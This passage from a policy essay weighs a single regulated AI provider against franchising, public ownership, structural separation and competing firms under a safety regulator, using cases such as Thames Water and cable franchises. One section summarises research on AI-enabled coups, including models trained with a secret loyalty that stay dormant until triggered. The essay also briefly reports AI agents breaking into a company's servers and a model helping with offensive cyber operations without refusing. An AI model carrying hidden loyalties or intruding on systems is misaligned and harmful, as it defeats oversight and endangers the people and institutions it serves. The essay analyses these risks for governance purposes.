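Centralization helps when a single lapse is enough to cause a catastrophe, but hurts when the harm grows faster than the provider's reach. The argument for a single provider is therefore much stronger if the main concern is an engineered pandemic than if it is fraud or attacks on infrastructure.

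The argument also depends on whether the single provider would be as careful as each of the five. A single provider would be safer against a pandemic as long as its yearly risk of a lapse stayed below 23 percent, but to be safer against the theft of records, it would need a risk below 5 percent. It could afford more security staff, but it would also attract attackers who now divide their efforts among several firms. Its advantage shrinks if competing firms tend to fail together. If half of each firm's risk came from a weakness that all five shared, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would fall from 23 percent to about 14 percent.

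### Theft, insiders and surveillance

A thief who copied the provider's model could run it with no safeguards. Forethought expects a single large project to be harder to steal from than several smaller ones, since it would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to defend them and closer help from the government. But its model would be more valuable, so foreign spies would try harder and start sooner. A very large organisation also has more employees and buildings that spies could use to get in.

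Forethought does not know which effect would be larger. It thinks centralization would do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. The American government could also require several companies to have strong security, or provide it for them.

Guards and locks protect less against employees. American prosecutors say that in 2015 a Twitter engineer secretly working for Saudi Arabia looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts, including those of some critics of the Saudi government. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, legal troubles and business plans. A corrupt employee of a single provider might reach almost anybody's records, rather than only those held by one of five providers. The company could reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve each search and having outsiders inspect the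 log.

The government itself might misuse records of users' requests. Finding a terrorist whose requests look innocent individually means keeping everyone's requests and comparing them, and officials could use the same system to find journalists' sources or the organisers of a protest. With several providers, officials would have to obtain the records from each, and one of them might resist in court. A law creating a single provider would need to require officials to get a warrant to obtain the content of conversations, and to limit how long the company kept those conversations.

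### Seizure of power

The people in charge of the provider could do more damage than any customer. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought observe that anyone seizing power has so far needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. AI systems able to do these people's jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

A head of state or company might openly order AI systems to obey him personally. Somebody with access to training might instead give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the person it served needed it. A small group might also keep the most powerful models for itself and use them to plan, persuade or attack computer networks while everyone else had weaker ones.

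Competition makes it harder for a lab to withhold its best models or hide a model's secret loyalty. A lab with rivals loses customers if it doesn't sell its best models, whereas a monopolist can hold them back without that risk. Rivals also have staff with the skill to discover a secret loyalty, and a commercial reason to expose it. A single provider's outside inspectors might have the skill, but they would have only the access that the provider or the law gave them.

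A single provider would probably become closer to the government. A president can deal much more intensively with the leaders of one company than with those of five. In the 2026 dispute over military uses of Claude, Anthropic and the Defense Department were separate centres of power that could obstruct each other. If the only AI provider and the executive branch worked as one organisation, a legislature or court that opposed them would have no comparable AI of its own.

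An AI-enabled coup is a much more speculative danger than theft or surveillance, because nobody has carried one out and existing models may be unable to replace enough of the people a coup requires. It still deserves weight because a commission could not reverse one afterwards. Regulation could strictly limit a monopoly's political activities and its dealings with the executive, but Forethought notes that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival," so a government could abandon them.

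### The debate over a single Western project

In a note, Forethought considers merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more ambitious plan than a regulated utility. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Supporters hope that a single project would not have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of commercial rivals.

The merger would reduce that pressure, though teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate firms even without a merger. The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power and gained a longer lead, it would have time to pause when AI became most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own labs, spending more and stealing more. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic. If politicians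 had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it difficult to stop it when its safety staff asked them to.

Forethought thinks centralization is "probably net bad," mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It would change its mind if only a single project could keep its models secure, or if the danger from AI systems themselves or from world-ending weapons outweighed the danger of dictatorship. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with harmful goals below 10 percent, lower than many others do. A reader who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still favour one project.

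Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an even greater concentration of power. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. A national utility commission would have little control over such an organisation.

The note concludes that the good and bad versions of each arrangement differ more from each other than the arrangements do. For example, several labs could keep competing but need a public body's approval to train any much more capable model. One body would then control the most dangerous decisions, as supporters of a merger want, without one company having all the customers and their records.

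### How police work with competing telephone companies

Telephones offer some evidence on whether governments can control misuse when several firms provide a service. Criminals have used them since the bootleggers of the Prohibition era. Lawrence points out that the three largest American mobile operators together receive thousands of requests a day from law enforcement agencies. The operators have special centres to answer these requests and standard ways of supplying the data. Smaller operators must answer them too.

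Congress made this possible with several laws. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires carriers to be able to conduct lawful wiretaps. Other statutes set out what information officials can demand, how much evidence they need and when a judge must approve. Lawrence concludes that competition and many points of access are compatible with effective policing, as long as both governments and companies pay for it.

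He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Most telephone companies operate mainly in one country, while AI companies serve the world. Police also usually ask a carrier for records about someone they already suspect, often after a crime. An AI provider has to decide within seconds whether to help a stranger, and a wiretap order the following week is too late if the answer was dangerous. So the history of telephone companies is better evidence that competing firms can help investigators than that they can prevent misuse.

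Competing companies can share the work of detecting misuse, as some internet companies already do. They screen messages for child sexual abuse images and report any they find to one national centre, which passes the reports to the police. AI companies could report serious attempts at misuse to a common centre, which might recognise when someone has spread a harmful project across several providers. The centre would hold sensitive information about some innocent people, but far less than a company that held every conversation.

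Many scam calls enter the American telephone network through small carriers that do little to stop them. Since 2021, other carriers have had to refuse calls from any carrier that has not registered its plan against illegal calls with the Federal Communications Commission. In August 2025 the commission removed more than 1,200 companies from the register. Scam calls continue, but the rule gives carriers a strong reason to act, because they would lose their business if other carriers refused their calls. Cloud companies could likewise refuse to host AI services that failed a common safety standard, though this would not affect models running on people's own computers.

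### Models outside the provider's control

Many people can already run open-weight models. The large ones need specialised equipment, but Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that some are small enough to run on a personal device.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban abusers or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk as persistent and irreversible, since users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Some models help with misuse even when unmodified. According to The Decoder, the British and American testing institutes found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, though it was well behind the leading American models in skill.

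Open-weight models limit what a single provider's safeguards can achieve. Suppose the provider stops 95 of every 100 attackers, but 60 of those 95 carry out their attacks with an open-weight model instead. The provider then prevents only 35 attacks, and stricter filters would not stop the other 60.

Safeguards on hosted models still delay attackers' access to the most capable tools. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, and it regards this gap as time for defenders to fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools. Several companies with strong safeguards can provide the same delay as one. A monopoly would lengthen it only by moving further ahead of open-weight developers or slowing them down.

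A single provider might slow developers such as Moonshot somewhat by making its model harder to copy. In July 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If there were only one advanced American model to copy, its owner could watch for suspicious customers and cut them off everywhere. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two AI specialists, one of them at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation explains most of the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

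The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies across the economy were also using Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use was hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, among the users. The companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and stocktaking.

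### What exclusivity would require

To make one provider the only source of advanced AI, a government would have to stop other firms in its territory from training competing models. This is the easier part, because training frontier models takes huge data centres that officials can find and license. The government would also have to forbid people to publish, download or run capable open-weight models, and enforce the ban on millions of computers.

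In the 1990s the United States tried to control the spread of strong encryption software by treating it as a weapon that people could not export without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters meanwhile printed the program in books, exported them legally and scanned the pages overseas. The government relaxed most of the controls by 2000.

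Courts in that period began to treat computer code as a form of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A government might be able to defend a narrow ban on models that had failed a safety test. It would have more trouble defending a ban on every model that competed with its chosen provider, because many of those models would be harmless.

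People disagree about whether even the narrow ban would work. An August article in Tech Policy Press argued that safety reviews are pointless unless the government can ban the models that fail. It also quoted the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. Peng is probably right about foreign intelligence services and skilled criminals. But large models need expensive hardware, which many people rent, and cloud companies could check for banned models. These checks would stop some less capable attackers, who may need an AI's help most. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can work after weights are published only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

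Enforcement would also be expensive for businesses. The House committees compared Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Congress and the administration have so far chosen milder measures for AI. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation and was relying on procurement bans and support for American alternatives. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would move the country further from exclusivity by promoting American open models.

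Control by one country's provider would also need China's cooperation. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called both for more open-source development and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Uren cites reports that China was considering export limits on open-weight models. Such limits would make access much easier to control, but the world would then have at least one American provider and one Chinese one, and neither country's regulator could govern the other country's provider.

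Foreign customers have their own reasons to resist a single provider, and the more tightly a government controls that provider, the more other countries will pay for an alternative. According to Fortune (2026), the June export controls on Fable 5 applied even to Anthropic employees who were not American citizens. An article in Lawfare reported that the episode damaged trust abroad even after the government reversed the decision. A Japanese lab advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

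Exclusivity could also leave victims of an attack without help. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Uren reports that it worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. If OpenAI had been the only lawful provider, Hugging Face would have needed OpenAI's permission to analyse the attack this way.

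## Public ownership, franchising, separation and competition as alternatives

A government can respond to high fixed costs without protecting one private monopolist. It can auction the right to provide the service, own the provider, run a public service beside the private ones, or bar the provider from competing in businesses that depend on its service. It can also let several firms compete and regulate only the safety of their models. The choice matters most when a provider performs badly and has to be replaced.

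### Auctioning the right to serve

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz questioned whether a natural monopoly needs a price commission. One firm may be the cheapest supplier, but many firms can compete to be that firm, and a town could give the contract to whichever one promised the lowest price. In the hypothetical town where one waterworks breaks even at $1.40 per cubic metre, a bid of $1.80 would beat a bid of $2, and the bidding would continue down towards $1.40. The town would not have to audit anyone's costs, and it could replace a bad operator at the next auction.

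Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 with the history of a cable television franchise in Oakland, California. The lowest bidder, Focus Cable, had offered basic service for $1.70 a month, about half the next bid. It then fell behind schedule, found construction cost more than expected, and asked for easier terms. Cancelling the franchise would have left Oakland with a lawsuit, a long delay and a half-built network, so the city agreed to renegotiate.

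Williamson's explanation was that no long-term contract can provide for everything that might happen, and that the winning bidder gains an advantage as soon as it starts work. It owns the cables and knows the system, so a rival can no longer bid on equal terms. Near the end of the contract, it also has little reason to maintain equipment that a successor may take over.

The cost of replacing an operator determines how much it can demand. Suppose a rival would supply a country's AI services for $10 billion a year, but changing providers would cost $6 billion in disruption. With three years left on the contract, the provider can ask for up to $12 billion a year before it is worth replacing. Firms that foresee this will bid below cost. On a five-year contract, a firm with costs of $10 billion a year can bid $7 billion, raise its price to $12 billion after two years, and break even. Customers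 pay no more in total in this example, but the contract may go to the firm that is best at renegotiating instead of the one with the lowest costs.

Cities rarely carried out the threat to replace a cable company. The economist Mark Zupan found in the 1980s that the existing operator had lost only seven of about 3,500 franchise renewals. Good service could explain some of those renewals, but it is unlikely to explain so many.

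An operator is easier to replace when it owns few of the assets the service needs, as British railways show. Private companies running trains between London and Edinburgh got into financial trouble in 2009 and again in 2018, and each time a state-owned company took over without stopping the service. Another body owned the track, leasing companies owned the trains, and the staff transferred to the new employer.

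An AI franchise would be fairly easy to specify for an existing model. The contract could name the model and set its speed, availability and score on tests the operator had not seen. A franchise for frontier models would be much harder to specify. Officials writing a five-year contract in 2021 could not have described the coding agents that businesses were buying in 2026, so the winning bidder would have set the price of those agents without competition. A one-year contract would be easier to write, but no company would build data centres or begin long research projects for a contract that short.

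The government might therefore own the trained model and auction only the job of running it. Several operators could serve different regions, and replacing one would be much like replacing a train company. Somebody would still have to train the next model, though, and that research has the large fixed cost. An auction would therefore work best for running the model, where the argument for monopoly is weakest because the fixed cost is smaller.

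### Public ownership

If the state owns the provider, ministers can dismiss its managers without waiting for a contract to end. Interest in public ownership grew in 2026 after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Senator Sanders proposed public ownership of half of the big AI firms, and officials in the Trump administration held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about government shareholdings or profit-sharing.

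In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, which is outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try them, whereas under public ownership officials would decide which firms and technical methods deserved support. He also fears for free speech, because the owner of a communications technology can influence what people say with it. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

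His argument about discovery is persuasive while several labs compete. Partial state ownership could also weaken that competition, since a government that owned half of each of five rivals would gain little when one took customers from another, and could lose money when a newcomer took customers from any of them. The argument applies much less to a true monopoly, because a single private provider would also choose which methods to try. A tax on that provider's profits would also give a hospital no remedy if the provider cut off its service.

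Public ownership has worked fairly well in slower-moving industries. Public bodies supply Nebraska's electricity, and across the United States, customers of publicly owned utilities generally pay less than customers of private ones, partly because of tax advantages. This is weak evidence about how well a publicly owned AI provider would do research, because electricity distributors do little of it.

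Public ownership also does not guarantee that a provider will admit its mistakes. Between 1999 and 2015, Britain's state-owned Post Office used evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches, charging them with theft and false accounting. For years it insisted that the system was reliable. Ministers had the power to replace the Post Office's managers but accepted their account, and campaigners, journalists and the courts had to expose the truth. If a public AI provider gave people wrong answers, ministers could be just as slow to doubt it, and they would also share the blame.

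### A public option or a cooperative

Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option, a service that the government provides at a set price while private firms continue to sell theirs. The public option limits private prices because customers can switch to it, and private competition gives the public service a reason to improve. They cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's refuse collectors became more productive after private companies began collecting in some districts.

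Suppose a public AI service used an open-weight model and charged $5 for a legal summary. If customers valued a private provider's better summary at $3 more, that provider could charge at most $8, even if it had no private rivals. The public service would not limit the price of work that only the private model could do. A public lab that trained its own frontier model could limit prices more tightly, but it would duplicate research, which relying on a single provider is supposed to avoid.

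Narechania and Sitaraman would start with a public cloud computing service, which could give researchers and small companies affordable computing power. Japan's government has been building a supercomputer for this purpose. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has planned a national research resource for AI but has not settled how much of the computing would be bought from commercial cloud companies. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that buying it from the dominant companies would strengthen the firms that a public option is meant to discipline.

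They also suggest cooperatives, which their users own. In the early nineteenth century, American states chartered monopolies to run turnpikes, canals and banks, and often restricted the votes of large shareholders so that the customers who held shares kept control. Customer-owners have little to gain from overcharging themselves. Universities, nonprofits and government agencies could own a research cloud on the same principle. This would be harder for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Most of them would never vote, and their interests differ, as when a hospital wants stricter safeguards than a security firm does.

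A public or cooperative service could immediately take over some of a failing provider's customers, which neither an auction nor a change of managers can do. But it would need spare computing capacity, and customers would have to accept a weaker model if the service's own model had fallen behind.

### Thames Water

The water industry in England and Wales is the closest thing to a national test of private regulated monopoly. In 1989 the government sold ten regional companies, free of debt, to investors and created a regulator, Ofwat, which limits their prices for five years at a time. The largest, Thames Water, has 16 million customers. By 2026 it owed about £20 billion.

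Owners of a regulated company can earn a much higher return if the company borrows. Suppose it has £10 billion of assets that earn £600 million a year. If shareholders supplied all the money, they earn 6 percent. If they supplied £2 billion and the company borrowed the rest at 4 percent, it pays £320 million in interest and leaves them £280 million, a return of 14 percent. But if earnings fall by half, to £300 million, the company can't cover its interest, and a monopoly that people need every day is close to bankruptcy.

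In 2024 Thames Water's shareholders cancelled a planned investment. KKR, the American investment firm chosen as preferred partner in a £4 billion rescue, withdrew in June 2025 (Haile and Gill 2025, *Can water regulation be ‘reset’?*). The following month the Independent Water Commission, appointed by the government and led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reported on the whole industry. Its *Roadmap to rebuild trust in water sector unveiled in major new report* describes a system in which nobody had a clear view of a whole company. Environmental and drinking-water regulators set requirements that determined much of a company's costs, while Ofwat separately decided how much the company could collect from customers. Nobody properly monitored the condition of pipes and treatment works.

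The commission recommended merging the regulators, supervising each company more closely, and setting a minimum level of shareholders' capital. On the day of the report, the government agreed to abolish Ofwat, according to CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* (2025). The following May, the government admitted that the system had "relied too heavily on water companies marking their own homework" (Water Briefing, 2026). But on December 2, 2026, the Liberal Democrats complained in *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill* that ministers still had not introduced the promised legislation, and Ofwat was still in charge.

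British law allows a failing water company to be replaced through special administration, in which the High Court appoints an administrator to keep the water running while the company restructures and finds new owners. The EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), a summary of a report by MPs, says this threat has been weak because the law is vague about poor performance. Ministers who relied on that ground would risk a court battle, and only insolvency seems a safe one. A company can therefore keep its licence despite polluting rivers for years, as long as it pays its debts.

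Cost is another obstacle. *Burnham shelves Thames Water administration plans over costs* (Armstrong, 2026) reported in August that the prime minister had paused a plan for special administration, though he had campaigned for more public control of utilities. Thames Water put the cost to taxpayers at more than £2 billion, and a 2024 report by the advisory firm Teneo estimated £4.1 billion for 18 months. Thames Water stood to benefit from a high estimate, and the MPs thought a later sale might recover some of the money.

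Fines have not worked well either. The MPs expect Thames Water to incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years, which will leave it less money for repairs and so lead to more failures and more fines. Its creditors asked for relief from fines as a condition of investing. The MPs objected that this would reward failure.

Those creditors are now the most likely new owners. Their latest offer would put in £3.5 billion of new equity and write off £6.4 billion of debt, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). The government would get a golden share, which would let it veto matters such as a change of control. The company's board recommended the plan, but Ofwat had yet to decide as of December 2, according to Wraight's *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (2026). The company has meanwhile agreed with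 senior creditors to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, if a court approves, and it remains the operator for 16 million people more than two years after the shareholders left.

The EFRA Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) calls drinking water one of the few parts of the system that work relatively well. Changing the type of owner does not solve every problem. Welsh Water has had no shareholders since 2001, but Ofwat found that it had misreported its leakage for years, and the company agreed to pay about £40 million for its customers' benefit. Ministers are nevertheless preparing for a larger public role. Existing law limits the state to less than 3 percent of the shares in any major water company. Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reports that the planned bill would remove this limit, though the government still expects private investors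 to finance the industry.

An AI provider would probably be harder to rescue than Thames Water. Water pipes last for decades, but during an 18-month administration an AI provider's researchers could resign and its best model could fall well behind foreign ones. An administrator would also inherit long computing contracts, which in Anthropic's case come to about $900 billion. A country that chose a single provider would need a special administration law before it came to depend on that provider. The law would have to define poor performance clearly, give the administrator the models and the software to run them, and set aside money to pay staff and suppliers. It should also require the provider to have enough shareholders' capital to survive a bad year without a government rescue.

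### Keeping the provider out of other businesses

Structural separation forbids a company to operate in certain related markets. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that a railway with its own coal mine could not treat its coal better than a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation more reliable than a neutrality rule like the one Ramzanali and Rajan proposed. A regulator enforcing neutrality has to compare prices, speeds and queues, often after a complaint from a customer who is afraid of its supplier, while one enforcing separation mainly has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business.

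If the law kept model providers out of applications, Anthropic could sell Claude to makers of coding tools but could not sell Claude Code. It would have no tool of its own to favour, but it could still favour one customer over another, perhaps in return for payment. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore combine separation with a requirement to treat customers equally.

Separation can raise prices if one monopoly becomes two. Suppose running a model costs $20 a month per user, and 100 − p million people will subscribe at p dollars a month. A monopolist that owns both the model and the application charges $60 and has 40 million subscribers. If separate monopolists own them, the model company charges the application company $60 per user, the application company charges the public $80, and only 20 million people subscribe. If many applications compete and cost little to make, the second markup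 disappears and the price returns to $60. A commission would have to control the price of the model to bring the subscription price below $60.

The more serious loss would be in research, because a separated lab would have to learn from application companies where its models fail, and those companies might want payment or refuse to share the information. The boundary between models and applications would also move. A chat window is clearly an application, but a model that searches the web, writes a program and tests it does work that once needed separate software. The Federal Communications Commission had a similar problem from the 1960s onwards, when it tried to separate telephone transmission from computer services that ran over the same lines. It had to revise its definitions as telephone equipment turned into computers.

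Narechania and Sitaraman put more emphasis on separating cloud computing from the layers above it. Cloud companies would sell computing power to all AI developers on the same terms, and a new lab would not have to rent computers from a rival. Google, which has its own chips, data centres, models and applications, would have to split up. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that chips and data centres might work better under one owner, in which case a company could own both but not the layers above them. However, a lab that cannot own data centres must rely on contracts for computing power, and very long contracts create the risk of bankruptcy that Anthropic already faces.

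Separation would make a failing provider easier to replace, because other companies would own the data centres and applications, which could work with its successor. But separation would not itself create a successor. The break-up of the Bell System, for instance, opened the equipment market but left customers with one local telephone company.

### Several firms under one safety regulator

Congress is considering a different kind of regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

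The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its original version, introduced in July, focused on audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with duties that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

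The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable to third parties for unintended actions by their models. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require human oversight of the developer's research, so the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

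These three proposals include inspection and licensing, as public utility regulation does, but only for safety. They don't regulate prices or access, so they have no rate cases or general duty to serve, and they don't assume or protect a monopoly. They resemble aviation safety law, under which a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft while airlines compete on fares.

Competition also makes a regulator's threats more believable. If the regulator blocks one company's model, customers can use another's, and if a company goes bankrupt, its rivals can take over much of its business without an administrator. Ministers hesitated to remove Thames Water's owners partly because the water had to keep flowing, and a regulator would face the same difficulty with a single AI provider. Under any of the three proposals, it could block a dangerous new model but could do nothing about an unfair price for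 the old one.

Safety regulation can still favour the companies it covers. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers became public. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Competition doesn't always correct this kind of pressure, since rival companies may all want a weak regulator.

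A safety regulator is the most suitable of these arrangements for 2026 because there are several strong AI firms. It can work alongside a neutrality rule and a public option, and the government could still add price control if one firm later becomes dominant. Public ownership, or a franchise that shut out rivals, would be much harder to reverse.

| Option | Price | Access | Reliability | Capture | Misuse |
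|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private monopoly | Controlled, if the commission can learn the costs | Duty to serve | Single point of failure | High risk, with no rival to object | One gatekeeper, except for open-weight models |
| Franchise | Low bid, then renegotiation | Limited to what the contract covers | May decline before the contract ends | High risk at renegotiation | Rules may date before the contract ends |
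| Public ownership | Set by politics or a commission | Can be universal | Single point of failure | Owner may protect its own company | One gatekeeper, with more danger of surveillance |
| Public option | Limits private prices for similar work | Alternative for refused customers | Adds a backup | Gives government its own experts | One more provider to secure |
| Structural separation | Model still needs price control | Fairer to application makers | Easier to replace a failed provider | Fewer businesses for the firm to protect | Little change |
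| Several firms under a safety regulator | Left to competition | Customers can switch | Backups, if firms share few suppliers | Rivals may object or lobby together | Minimum standard for every firm |
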